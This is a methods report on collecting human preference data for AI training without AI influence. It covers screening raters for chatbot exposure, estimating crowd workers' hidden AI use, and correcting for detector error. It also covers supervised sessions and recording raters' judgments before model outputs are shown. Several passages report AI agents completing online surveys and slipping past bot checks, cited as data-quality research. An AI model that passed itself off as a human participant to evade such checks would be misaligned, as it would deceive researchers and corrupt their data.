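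These data do not separate speakers who use chatbots from speakers who don't. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) has a similar gap, because it uses technology and science podcasts on the assumption that their speakers had encountered model text directly or indirectly. The flat result in sports suggests that the words did not spread quickly through ordinary talk, although sports commentators may have little use for "delve". Influence on non-users is plausible, but neither study shows it.

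Direct contact with a chatbot can quickly change people's word choice. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. When asked which word they preferred, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time.

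### Asking candidates about their exposure

"Do you use AI?" is a poor screening question. People who use AI features built into a phone or search engine may answer no, and a person who tried a chatbot once may answer yes. Questions about behaviour over a fixed period work better:

- On how many of the past 30 days did you type or speak to an AI assistant? (The question should name the common ones, including those inside office software and search engines.)
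- Have you used one in the past three months to write, edit or judge a piece of text?
- Does any software at your job propose text or decisions for you to approve?
- Have you ever done paid labelling work in which a computer suggested the answer?

None of these shows how much AI text someone has read, because readers often cannot recognize it. Candidates may also misremember what they have read. The worst problem is probably dishonesty, since a candidate who guesses what the collector wants has a financial reason to say it.

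When few candidates qualify, even a low rate of false claims can fill much of the panel with people who don't. Suppose one candidate in 20 qualifies, and 3% of the rest falsely claim to. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 qualify and about 29 lie, so 36% of the accepted panel are regular AI users. If one in five qualified, with the same rate of lying, only 11% of the panel would be impostors. *Bias in the Loop* cites a 2017 paper by Chandler and Paolacci on this problem, subtitled "When Most Prescreening Responses Are Honest but Most Study Participants Are Impostors".

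The collector should therefore hide the criterion. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues surveyed people about AI, waited a week, and then invited them to a labelling job that seemed unrelated. They did this to avoid influencing people's later answers, but a collector can copy the method, mix the AI questions with others about phones, reading and work, and repeat two of the questions later to catch people whose answers change.

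### Setting a limit

No experiment described here identifies a safe level of exposure. A twelve-round game changed people's words, which supports a strict limit, but the researchers measured the change minutes later, and a single chat a month ago may have had no lasting effect. Without better evidence, the limit should target the kinds of use most likely to teach someone a model's standards of quality. A reasonable starting rule would exclude anyone who has used an assistant to write or judge text in the past three months, or who has ever done paid labelling with AI suggestions, but would accept people who occasionally use an assistant to look things up.

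The collector should also store the answers as numbers instead of pass or fail, so that analysts can check whether raters just inside the limit label differently from raters well inside it.

Rating model answers also exposes raters to AI text. A rater who compares 500 pairs of answers reads 1,000 answers, possibly more model text than some casual users see in a year. To keep the panel's exposure low, a project has to replace raters after a set number of items and screen new ones each time.

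### Attitude as well as use

The remaining question is whether use is even the right thing to screen on. *Bias in the Loop* suggests that a rater's opinion of AI also matters. Its 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled exactly which ones were wrong. Each person judged ten tables. The experiment varied three conditions independently, which gave eight groups:

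- whether people who rejected a suggestion had to enter the correct figure
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which carried a wrong suggestion.

Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions had a clear effect. People who had to type in a correction rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their accuracy was similar (68% against 66%).

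Attitudes to AI made a more consistent difference. A week before the task, some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view left more errors uncorrected. They were also less accurate overall, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The researchers call attitude the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics. Demographic patterns were mixed, though people aged 35 and over missed fewer errors than younger ones. However, sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions.

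The attitude finding rests on the 1,230 participants who answered the survey. The other 1,554, whom the researchers recruited directly to the task, performed like the people who viewed AI favourably, so a collector who hires from such a platform without asking about attitudes to AI may get a panel that leans toward accepting suggestions. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment did not measure how attitudes affect unaided judgments. People caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules.

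When raters see suggestions, measuring their attitudes toward AI may matter as much as measuring their use of it, since a programmer may use an assistant every day and distrust everything it writes. Hiring only sceptics would replace one bias with another, so it is better to record attitudes and include a range of them in the panel. The researchers also recommend this, with demographics as a fallback when nobody has measured attitudes. For unaided judgments, a limit on raters' AI use is still the more direct safeguard.

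### Who is left after screening

AI use is more common among younger and more educated people, so a strict limit on AI use tends to leave an older and less educated panel. National surveys give only a rough idea of how many candidates will qualify, because people who do online tasks differ from the general population. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* had completed a median of 523 earlier tasks on the platform. The collector will learn more from a pilot survey of the actual pool. If 15 of 300 people in the pilot qualify, the estimate is 5%, but the true share could easily be anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%, a threefold difference in screening costs.

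In an invented example, half of a pool of candidates is under 40, and a limit on AI exposure passes 6% of the younger half and 34% of the older half. One candidate in five qualifies overall, but only 15% of the resulting panel is under 40. The collector could restore the balance by giving younger raters' labels more weight, but 200 raters would then be about as informative as 102 equally weighted ones, and the estimate would depend on 30 young people who are unusual for their age.

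People who don't use AI assistants may want different things from an assistant than users do, and weighting cannot fix this. A panel of non-users is therefore a questionable guide to how an assistant should behave for people who rely on one. It is better suited to judgments that don't depend on being a user, such as whether a medical explanation is clear to a stranger or whether a joke is offensive.

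People who do use AI may also refuse to work without it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it studied how much AI speeds up programmers. It paid 57 experienced open-source developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. More developers declined to take part than in an earlier version of the study because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The earlier version had paid $150 an hour, and METR thinks the lower rate contributed to the refusals.

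The missing tasks were mostly those where developers expected AI to help most, so METR concluded that its results probably understate the benefit of AI. Preference data could be skewed in the same way: if raters skip the long or tedious comparisons they would normally hand to a chatbot, the data set will contain too many easy ones. The collector should assign fixed items, record every item a rater skips or abandons, and compare these with the completed items. METR is considering shorter, more intensive studies with higher pay, which would probably help here too.

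### What a panel costs

Each usable rater may require many screening surveys, because most candidates exceed the limit on AI exposure, some who qualify never return, and others do careless work. *Bias in the Loop* paid £0.75 for a survey and £1.95 for the labelling task, and 39% of the people it surveyed later completed the task.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked 400 people to choose between pairs of scientific abstracts, and excluded 46.8% of the participants for failing attention checks, answering too fast or finishing too few items. The study was demanding for crowd workers, so others collecting feedback may lose fewer participants.

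The number of surveys needed is

surveys = raters wanted / (share who qualify × share who return × share who pass quality checks)

For 200 usable raters, this gives:

| Share who qualify | Surveys needed | Cost of surveys | Total with task pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (no limit) | about 960 | £720 | £1,460 |
| One in five | about 4,800 | £3,600 | £4,350 |
| One in twenty | about 19,300 | £14,500 | £15,200 |

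The totals leave out platform fees and staff time but include £730 in every row for task pay to raters whom the quality checks later reject. If one in twenty people qualifies, the collector spends about £72 on screening for each usable rater, and may run out of people on the platform before finding enough.

Giving each rater more items spreads this cost, but with diminishing returns. With the correlation of 0.05 used earlier, 20 labels from one person provide as much information about the average preference as 10 independent labels, and 200 labels provide as much as 18. The rater therefore reads ten times as much model text to provide less than twice the information.

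### How much independence this secures

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether low-exposure raters choose differently from regular AI users on the same preference data. Juzek and Ward come closest. They found that raters preferred, by 52.4% to 47.6%, abstracts containing more of the words that a Llama model uses much more often after training on human feedback. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a lead of only 0.1 points. They did not report how much the raters used AI, and it is still unclear whether such a preference reflects quality or habit.

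The test is simple to design. Low-exposure raters and regular users would judge the same pairs, without suggestions, and the collector would compare how often each group picked the answer in the model's style. The cost depends on the size of the difference. If regular users chose that answer 52.4% of the time and low-exposure raters 50%, detecting the gap with 80% power would take about 13,300 labels from each group, allowing for 20 labels per rater. Each group would need about 660 raters, and screening alone would cost about £48,000 if one in twenty people qualified as low-exposure. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 150 raters per group.

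Even a clear difference between the groups could have other explanations, because they would also differ in age, education and interests. A stronger design would recruit only low-exposure people, ask a random half to use an assistant daily for a month, and then compare the two halves' choices. This would measure the effect of a month of exposure, but not of several years.

Until someone runs such a test, the case for exclusion is strongest for people who have labelled with AI suggestions, particularly from the model being trained or its predecessors. Excluding them is easy if they are a small part of the pool. The case for excluding everyone who uses an assistant is weaker, and recruiting is expensive if only one in twenty candidates qualifies. For most collections, a sensible compromise is to hire a mixed panel, record each person's exposure and attitude, and keep a smaller low-exposure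 group for the test labels. Frequent users may also be more tempted to consult a chatbot during the task, and limiting past use reduces this risk but does not remove it.

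## Keeping raters from using AI during the task

Even raters with little AI exposure may consult a chatbot while they work. Most measurements of how often raters do this come from writing tasks. Researchers know much less about comparison tasks, where raters only click on the response they prefer.

### The first estimates, from 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for a 2019 study, and it was 99% accurate on test examples. They then applied it to 46 new summaries by 44 workers. The estimated share written with a language model was 46% if they counted summaries with more than a 50% probability of being machine-written, and 33% if they required a probability of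 98%. This range reflects only the choice of threshold. Allowing for chance in such a small sample widens it to between 20% and 61%.

In a second study, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, moved the task to Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. They randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, which combined three forms of request with three technical set-ups. The classifier estimated these shares of AI use:

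| | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Request to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use a model and showing them the abstract as an image together cut the estimated share who used one from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking them to use their own words had no clear effect. Each group had only about 80 workers and an uncertainty of roughly six points either way, so small differences between groups mean little.

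These safeguards had side effects. Among summaries that the classifier judged human, those by workers who received the direct request kept 6.2% fewer of the abstract's key terms. People who would otherwise have used a chatbot may have written their own summaries carelessly. Disabling copy and paste also removes a useful sign of AI use. In an earlier round with no restrictions, the classifier attributed 55% of summaries to a model when the worker had copied text, and 9% otherwise.

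Asking raters afterwards whether they used AI catches only some of those who did. In one study, strict heuristics, such as finishing faster than anyone could read and type, flagged 31 workers. Only 11 of them admitted using AI, although the researchers had promised that admitting it would not affect their pay or their accounts. Another 31 of the 689 workers the heuristics did not flag also admitted it.

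### Rates in 2025 and 2026

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. It counted people as suspected AI users if they admitted using AI or pasted in long pieces of outside text. In the basic version of the survey, this identified 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The 8% figure does not show that AI use on Prolific has fallen since 2023, because an opinion survey gives people less reason to use a chatbot than a medical summary does, and this method misses most AI users who do not paste.

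When the researchers asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, the number of suspected users fell from four to none, a difference that chance could explain. When they disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of respondents still used a model and that 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though people also do this for reasons other than using AI. For the main study, the researchers added bot tests and blocked pasting, but 4.7% of participants still tried to copy or paste. Several participants who passed every check submitted identical nonsense.

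AI agents, programs that can operate a browser and complete a survey on their own, are a separate risk. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and flagged 11–16% of those on Mechanical Turk as automated, compared with at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like those of older scripted bots than those of AI agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and employs its lead author, Andrew Gordon. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI agents could complete surveys undetected, objected that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not given them its detector.

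*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) found much higher rates. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people who took them in person. The two studies used different tests, and careless people at home may fail such tests more often than people in a supervised room.

Researchers do not always remove AI text when they find it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 13.6% kept the affected answers without marking them. Researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond, so the share who have noticed AI use may be lower than 44% in the field as a whole.

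### Paid raters at AI companies

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often the contractors who rate answers for AI companies use AI to do it, but journalists have reported that it happens. Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (September 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their work for it. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which draws on the same report, adds that one contractor said colleagues used AI "all the time". Under the guidelines, reviewers were to judge the overall pattern of a person's work and not use AI detectors, which were described as unreliable. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said its contracts forbid language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

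HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays similar interviews from New Scientist. One worker who had used AI against the rules was later promoted to catching others who did, with software that took random screenshots. Another was afraid of losing her income, so she began using a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines, and then found it easier to use one for everything. Strict enforcement of complicated guidelines may push some raters toward AI. These are individual accounts that mix writing tasks with rating tasks, so they cannot show how much preference data comes from chatbots.

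### What platform checks can detect

Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* describes two automated checks that the platform offers, one for language model use and one for bots. The first monitors behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs while someone answers a free-text question. Prolific advises against using it for studies with no free text or only very short answers. The bot check covers every type of question, but it looks for automation, so it is not designed to catch a person who reads a chatbot's answer and clicks the matching option.

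Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports that in Prolific's own tests the language-model check had a precision of 98.7%, meaning that almost everyone it flagged had used AI, and wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine answers. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, say that anyone adopting a detector needs both error rates, but Prolific does not give the check's sensitivity, the share of AI answers it catches.

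Prolific's published figures imply a sensitivity of about 46% if half of the answers in its test came from AI, and about 91% if a third did. Precision falls when AI use is rarer. In a study where 5% of answers come from AI, it would be about 80% with the lower sensitivity and 89% with the higher one, so between one in nine and one in five of the people flagged would not have used AI.

Gordon tested the bot check on 125 people and 125 runs by five AI agents, and it made no mistakes. With 125 runs, the true miss rate for those agents could still be as high as about 2.4%, and other agents may behave differently. Ordinary attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, caught the agents only 32% of the time.

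### Correcting for an imperfect detector

The share of raters that a detector flags is not the share who used AI, because every detector misses some users and flags some people who did nothing wrong. Its specificity is the share of honest raters it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share combines the users it catches and the honest raters it wrongly flags:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

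Rearranging gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an invented example, 1,000 raters write a short reason for each choice, and an AI-text detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 12% of the reasons. The estimated true share of AI-written reasons is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%.

The correction also shows what happens if the collector removes every flagged rater. About 93 raters used AI, and the detector caught 75 of them. It also flagged 45 honest raters, who make up more than a third of those removed. About 19 of the remaining 880 raters used AI.

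The result depends heavily on the specificity. The true share is 11.7% if the specificity is 97% instead of 95%, and 5.6% if it is 92%. Random variation in the flagged share adds a standard error of only about 1.4 points. A negative result means that the assumed specificity is too low for this group of raters, or that few of them used AI and random variation made the estimate negative.

The rates from the seven platforms ranged from 6% to 41%. With the in-person error rate of 2.4% and an assumed sensitivity of 100%, the formula lowers these to 3.7% and 39.5%. False alarms could therefore explain more than a third of the lowest rate but almost none of the highest.

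Collectors should measure both error rates on their own task. They can estimate specificity from supervised raters who cannot reach a chatbot. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because people told to use AI may not behave like people who use it secretly. Xu and Malkin tried this with 88 students and found that some behaviour common among online workers, such as visiting other websites, did not appear.

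### When the answer is one click

Raters who choose between two answers produce no text to examine, so the strongest evidence above does not apply directly to preference data. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether their suspected AI users had also used a chatbot for the multiple-choice questions. The results suggest that many had not, since three commercial models answered the survey's reading-comprehension question correctly but only 67.4% of the suspected users did, compared with 90.9% of other respondents. The suspected users may have clicked carelessly and used the chatbot only for questions that required writing.

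Answering speed is weak evidence that a rater used AI. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 63.6% of the researchers who had noticed AI use named unusually fast answers as a sign of it. But the respondents Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although the difference could be due to chance. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that the response-time patterns its researchers had taken as possible signs of bots on Prolific were not sufficient evidence.

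A chatbot saves raters little time in comparing two short answers, and a rater who wants to finish quickly can click at random instead, as one contractor in the OpenAI report admitted doing. A chatbot saves much more time when the answers are long or technical, so raters probably use AI most on the comparisons that take the most work. I know of no measurement that confirms this.

Asking raters to explain some of their choices would produce writing that text-based checks could examine. But this takes time, and a rater can write their own explanation for a choice that a chatbot made.

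A better method is to send a random share of raters to supervised sessions and compare their choices with those of raters at home. Suppose the supervised raters pick the same answer as a popular chatbot 58% of the time and the home raters 62%. If home raters who consult the chatbot always copy its answer, about 10% (4/42) of home labels came from it. Detecting a gap this small with 80% power would take about 4,600 labels from each group, assuming 20 labels per rater and the correlation used earlier. Random clicking at home would hide some of the AI use, because it pulls the match rate down toward 50%.

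### Supervised sessions and long-term raters

In a supervised session, raters work in a room or on a video call while someone watches, ideally on computers that cannot reach a chatbot. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest considering laboratory or supervised online studies where human judgment is crucial and other precautions are not enough. Xu and Malkin suggest locked-down browsers like those universities use for exams, with screen recording as a last resort. None of these researchers measured how much AI use such sessions prevent. Rilla and colleagues warn that recording raters raises privacy concerns, and Gordon told Retraction Watch that in-person participants are usually less diverse than online samples.

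Suppose raters earn £12 an hour and judge 20 pairs in that time, so each label costs £0.60. Adding a supervisor paid £25 an hour to watch eight raters, and £10 in travel per rater for each two-hour session, raises this to about £1, before the cost of the room.

Long-term employment makes AI use easier to notice because the collector sees many labels from each person. After 20 labels, a rater's rate of agreement with a chatbot has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so most differences between raters could be chance. After 1,000 labels, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and it is worth talking to a rater who agrees with the chatbot 10 points more often than colleagues do on similar items. That rater may simply have good judgment, so the collector should not fire anyone based on this figure alone.

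Secure work may also reduce raters' motive to use AI. One worker in the New Scientist interviews said that companies wanting quality data should offer quality contracts instead of low pay and projects that end without warning. No study in this report compares AI use between employees and temporary contractors.

| Measure | Evidence that it works | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
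| Direct request | 27.6% to 24.0% on its own, within the range of chance | Almost nothing, though written work may suffer | Raters who ignore it |
| Technical hurdles | 27.6% to 21.5% or 24.1% on their own | Some programming, lost evidence of AI use, possibly more useless answers | Raters who work around them |
| Detection | Catches some users of AI in written answers | Staff time and honest raters wrongly removed | Most one-click answers |
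| Supervised sessions | No measured rate | About two-thirds more per label in the example | Habits from earlier AI use, and people who cannot attend |
| Long-term raters | No measured rate | Pay between projects, and a smaller panel | AI use at home, and growing exposure to model text |

Asking raters not to use AI is still worthwhile, because it also stops some AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told agents to fill in their survey. Claude's agent completed it in 17 of 30 attempts and Perplexity's in 21. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Claude's agent refused all 30 times and Perplexity's completed it only 7 times. Google's Gemini agent refused both versions every time.

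Xu and Malkin also recommend recording copying and pasting instead of blocking it, which preserves evidence of possible AI use. Comparisons leave little such evidence, so if only some can be collected in supervised sessions, the test labels should take priority.

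## Recording the rater's judgment before any output is shown

A judgment is unaided only if the rater records it before seeing any output, suggestion or score from a model for that item. A comparison between two model outputs can never be fully unaided, because the rater has to read both before choosing. Even a supervised rater who has no access to a chatbot reads the model's own answers, and those can change the rater's idea of what a good answer looks like.

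Raters can record a lot from the prompt alone. The collector can then work out which output best fits that record and use the result as a label or as a check on the rater's later choice.

### What raters can record first

The fullest record of a rater's judgment is the rater's own answer to the prompt. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before they train it on comparisons. Unaided answers can serve as those examples and as references for checking the facts and advice in the model's outputs.

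Before seeing any output, a rater can write a list of criteria, which takes less writing than a full answer. Each criterion describes something a good answer must contain or avoid, and is weighted by importance. An output's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, and the output with the higher score is preferred. The list applies to any output for that prompt, including outputs from models that don't exist yet, whereas a choice between two outputs applies only to those two.

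Some prompts call for a position on a question, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor today or whether an assistant should take a side on a disputed election. The rater picks a position from a short list, which staff must write without a model's help, and the output that takes the same position is marked as preferred. Developers can also compare the model's positions with those of many raters. If 60% of raters hold a position and the model takes it in 95% of its answers, the model is treating a disputed question as settled.

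Raters can also rank answers that other people wrote to the same prompt. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons, and none of them contains model text if the writers worked without a chatbot. These comparisons show whether a reward model's scores still match people's choices when no model's style is involved, but they can't replace comparisons of the current model's outputs.

None of the studies in this section trained a model on labels made in these ways, so they are not evidence that the resulting assistant would be better.

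### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose a user writes, "A friend owes me £200 and hasn't mentioned it for three months. How do I ask for it back?" The rater's first screen shows only this prompt. The rater first chooses a position, picking "ask directly" over "drop a hint" and "let it go". The rater then writes a short answer, suggesting that the user send a text, ask when the friend can pay, and offer to take the money in parts. Next, the rater lists four criteria and gives each a weight. Finally, the rater ranks three answers written by raters in an earlier batch. This step comes last because other people's answers could influence the rater's own.

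The software saves everything, and the rater cannot go back. Only then does the second screen load the two outputs, with no suggestion beside them. Afterwards, someone who doesn't know which model wrote which output checks both against the rater's list:

| Criterion | Weight | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a message the user can send | 3 | Yes | No |
| Asks for the money directly | 2 | Yes | No |
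| Allows for the friend being short of money | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Fits on a phone screen | 1 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 7 | 3 |

Output A scores four points higher than output B on the criteria and also agrees with the rater's position. However, the rater chooses B because it sounds kinder and none of the criteria cover tone. The rater can add "sounds kind" as a criterion, which the software stores separately with a note that the rater added it after seeing the outputs. The record for this prompt then holds two labels, A from the criteria and B from the rater's choice.

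The criteria label is better for testing, because the rater would have written the same list whichever model had produced the outputs. The on-screen choice can reflect qualities that the rater forgot to list, so a developer might reasonably train on it if the rater made it before any suggestion appeared. Over thousands of prompts, the collector can count how often the two labels conflict and which model's outputs the on-screen choices favour. If those choices mostly favour the model in training, either that model is better at something the lists leave out or raters have come to like its style. Reading a sample of the conflicts should help to show which explanation is right.

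The collector can treat a lead in criteria scores as a probability of winning instead of a certain win. To do this, the collector multiplies the scores by a constant k, which sets how much each point matters, and puts them into the Bradley-Terry formula. The collector can estimate k without any model text by using the rater's ranking of human-written answers. The checker scores those answers against the same list, and the collector finds the k that best predicts the ranking. If k is 0.25, a four-point lead for A means the rater would prefer A about 73% of the time, and the developer can train on that probability.

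By the hundredth prompt, a rater has read nearly 200 outputs, which may influence the criteria they write next. Raters should therefore record their judgments for every prompt in the project before they see outputs for any of them. Having one group record the judgments and another compare the outputs is safer still. A small panel with little exposure to model text is well suited to the recording, since its members never have to read the model's outputs.

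### Why the first answer has to stay

To catch careless mistakes, some projects show raters a suggestion after they have answered and let them revise. The revised answer is not independent, even though the rater answered once before seeing the suggestion.

The pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* measured how far experts moved toward an AI's estimates. Its 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without help, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The mean weight of advice was 0.51, so on this measure the second estimates were about halfway from the experts' first estimates to the AI's. In a regression, the experts' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44.

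Both figures probably overstate the AI's influence. The researchers used a version of weight of advice that ignores direction:

|second − first| / (|second − first| + |second − AI|)

An expert who first says 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and then says 30% has moved away from the AI, but this formula still gives 0.25. It counts any change between the two estimates as movement, and the study had no group that judged the images twice without the AI, which would have shown how much of the change was ordinary inconsistency. The regression accounts for direction, but it would give an accurate AI some weight even if the experts ignored it, because their second estimates and the AI's both follow the true percentage.

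Other results suggest that at least some of the influence was real. The experts' average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 when they had the AI and no time limit, although practice may have helped. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, experts crossed to the AI's side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38.

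On the half of the images where the experts had only ten seconds, the mean weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Raters paid per item may feel similar pressure. The experts were also more confident with the AI than without it (3.64 against 3.30 on a five-point scale), and the more confident they were with the AI, the more they relied on it. A collector therefore can't use a rater's confidence to decide whether to accept a revised answer. Closer agreement among revised answers isn't a reliable guide either, because suggestions raise agreement even when they don't improve accuracy.

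Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, tested having people decide before seeing AI output within a single session. They gave 130 people two brain teasers that are known for tempting people into a wrong first answer. The first was the bat-and-ball problem, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, although most people want to say 10. The second was the Monty Hall problem, about whether to switch doors in a game show. Each problem had five possible answers. Participants with AI help could click on up to three prepared questions and read ChatGPT's replies, which were always right.

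| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 33% |
| AI available at once | 41 | 49% |
| Decided first, before seeing the AI | 39 | 38% |
| The same people, after they could ask the AI | 39 | 67% |

Hussein Keke and colleagues conclude that deciding first makes people reflect more. That may be so, but their experiment measured accuracy with an AI that was always right, and it did not measure independence. Since every correct answer was also the AI's answer, people who decided first ended up agreeing with the AI more often than people who had it from the start, and asked it about twice as many questions (1.33 each, against 0.63). If the AI had been wrong, the extra questions might have led more of them to adopt its mistakes.

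The result is also less certain than the table suggests. The difference between 49% and 67% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 34 points, and it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the three comparisons between groups. The researchers also excluded 20 of the 150 people they recruited, 17 of them for inconsistent answers such as reporting ChatGPT use without having clicked on a question. The group without AI is the largest, so most of the excluded people may have been in the groups with AI.

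The 38% is the most useful figure for someone collecting preference data. Before they saw the AI, the people who decided first did about as well as the group that never had it, and chance could easily explain the five-point gap. Their first answers were the independent ones, and the experiment would have lost them if the software had stored only the final answers.

The rater's first answer should be the label, even though it is wrong more often than the answer revised after seeing the model's suggestion. The developer already has the suggestion and can combine it with the first answer later, weighting each as the evidence supports, but nobody can recover the rater's own judgment from a blend of the two. The revised answer should go in a separate field, where the collector can use it to measure the suggestion's influence or find items that need a second rater. If the first answer contains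 an obvious slip, another rater who has not seen the suggestion can correct it.

Raters who know they can revise may not bother with the first answer. Hussein Keke and colleagues made the first answer optional, and nearly everyone gave one, but their participants had only two puzzles to solve. In a long project, a control arm gives raters a reason to take the first answer seriously, because it is final on those items. The collector can also base quality checks and bonuses on first answers only.

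The server should not send the outputs to the rater's browser until it has saved the rater's initial judgment. If the page loads them in the background while the rater is still writing, a curious rater can find them.

### What unaided answers lose in quality

People usually write worse answers without AI, so a rater's own answer is less useful as an example to imitate. Most of the evidence comes from medicine. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a randomized trial in which 92 physicians worked on five cases about how to treat a patient, with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher on the marking scheme (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case.

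Another trial found almost no loss. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points. Both groups could use ordinary reference works. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. One explanation that Goh and colleagues offered for the small gain, but did not test, is that the physicians held on to their first impressions.

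Two smaller comparisons also favour answers that involve AI. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* compared answers by 36 health workers in Lagos with and without GPT's help. Clinicians gave the aided answers equal or higher median ratings on all six measures, with a median of 4 for accuracy in both cases. In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, a version of GPT that relied on medical guidelines received higher ratings than five cardiologists for its answers to 71 questions about cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. The cardiologists had at least ten years' experience and could consult guidelines and research papers, but not generative AI.

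The judges in these comparisons were people, and some may already have preferred AI prose. Even so, a collector should not assume that a rater's own answer is better than the model's. Always marking the human answer as "chosen" would teach the reward model to penalise many good outputs. It is safer to check whether each output gives the same facts and advice as the rater's answer, and to ignore the wording.

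The two studies that let physicians use reference works without AI also suggest that raters can have books, guidelines and databases, as long as the collector blocks search pages that display AI summaries.

### Criteria that change once raters see outputs

The most serious objection to writing criteria first is that people don't know all their criteria until they see answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who use language models in their jobs assess a model's attempts to pick out names from tweets. The participants used EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 proposed criteria and they marked outputs as good or bad. Marking the outputs led them to change the criteria they were using, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. One participant said of a criterion, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

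Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after they saw a new kind of mistake. Five also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour. For example, two participants first required every name the model extracted to be a proper noun. When they saw that outputs often contained a few that were not, they wanted to require only that most were.

The developer needs to know about any unexpected kind of mistake that leads a participant to add a criterion. But if a participant relaxes "all" to "most" because the model rarely meets the stricter standard, the criterion is no longer independent of the model. If the developer then trains on the relaxed criterion, the training won't push the model to improve where it was weak.

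The collector should keep the original list of criteria unchanged and store each later addition with the output that prompted it. To decide whether an addition belongs in the list, the collector can ask new raters who have seen only the prompt whether a good answer should meet it. The model still influences which criteria those raters consider, but not whether they accept them.

Raters can also learn from examples without seeing the model's outputs. A participant in Shankar and colleagues' study said that everyone should look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Those examples could be answers written by people, including bad ones. But people make different mistakes from models, so raters will still miss some criteria.

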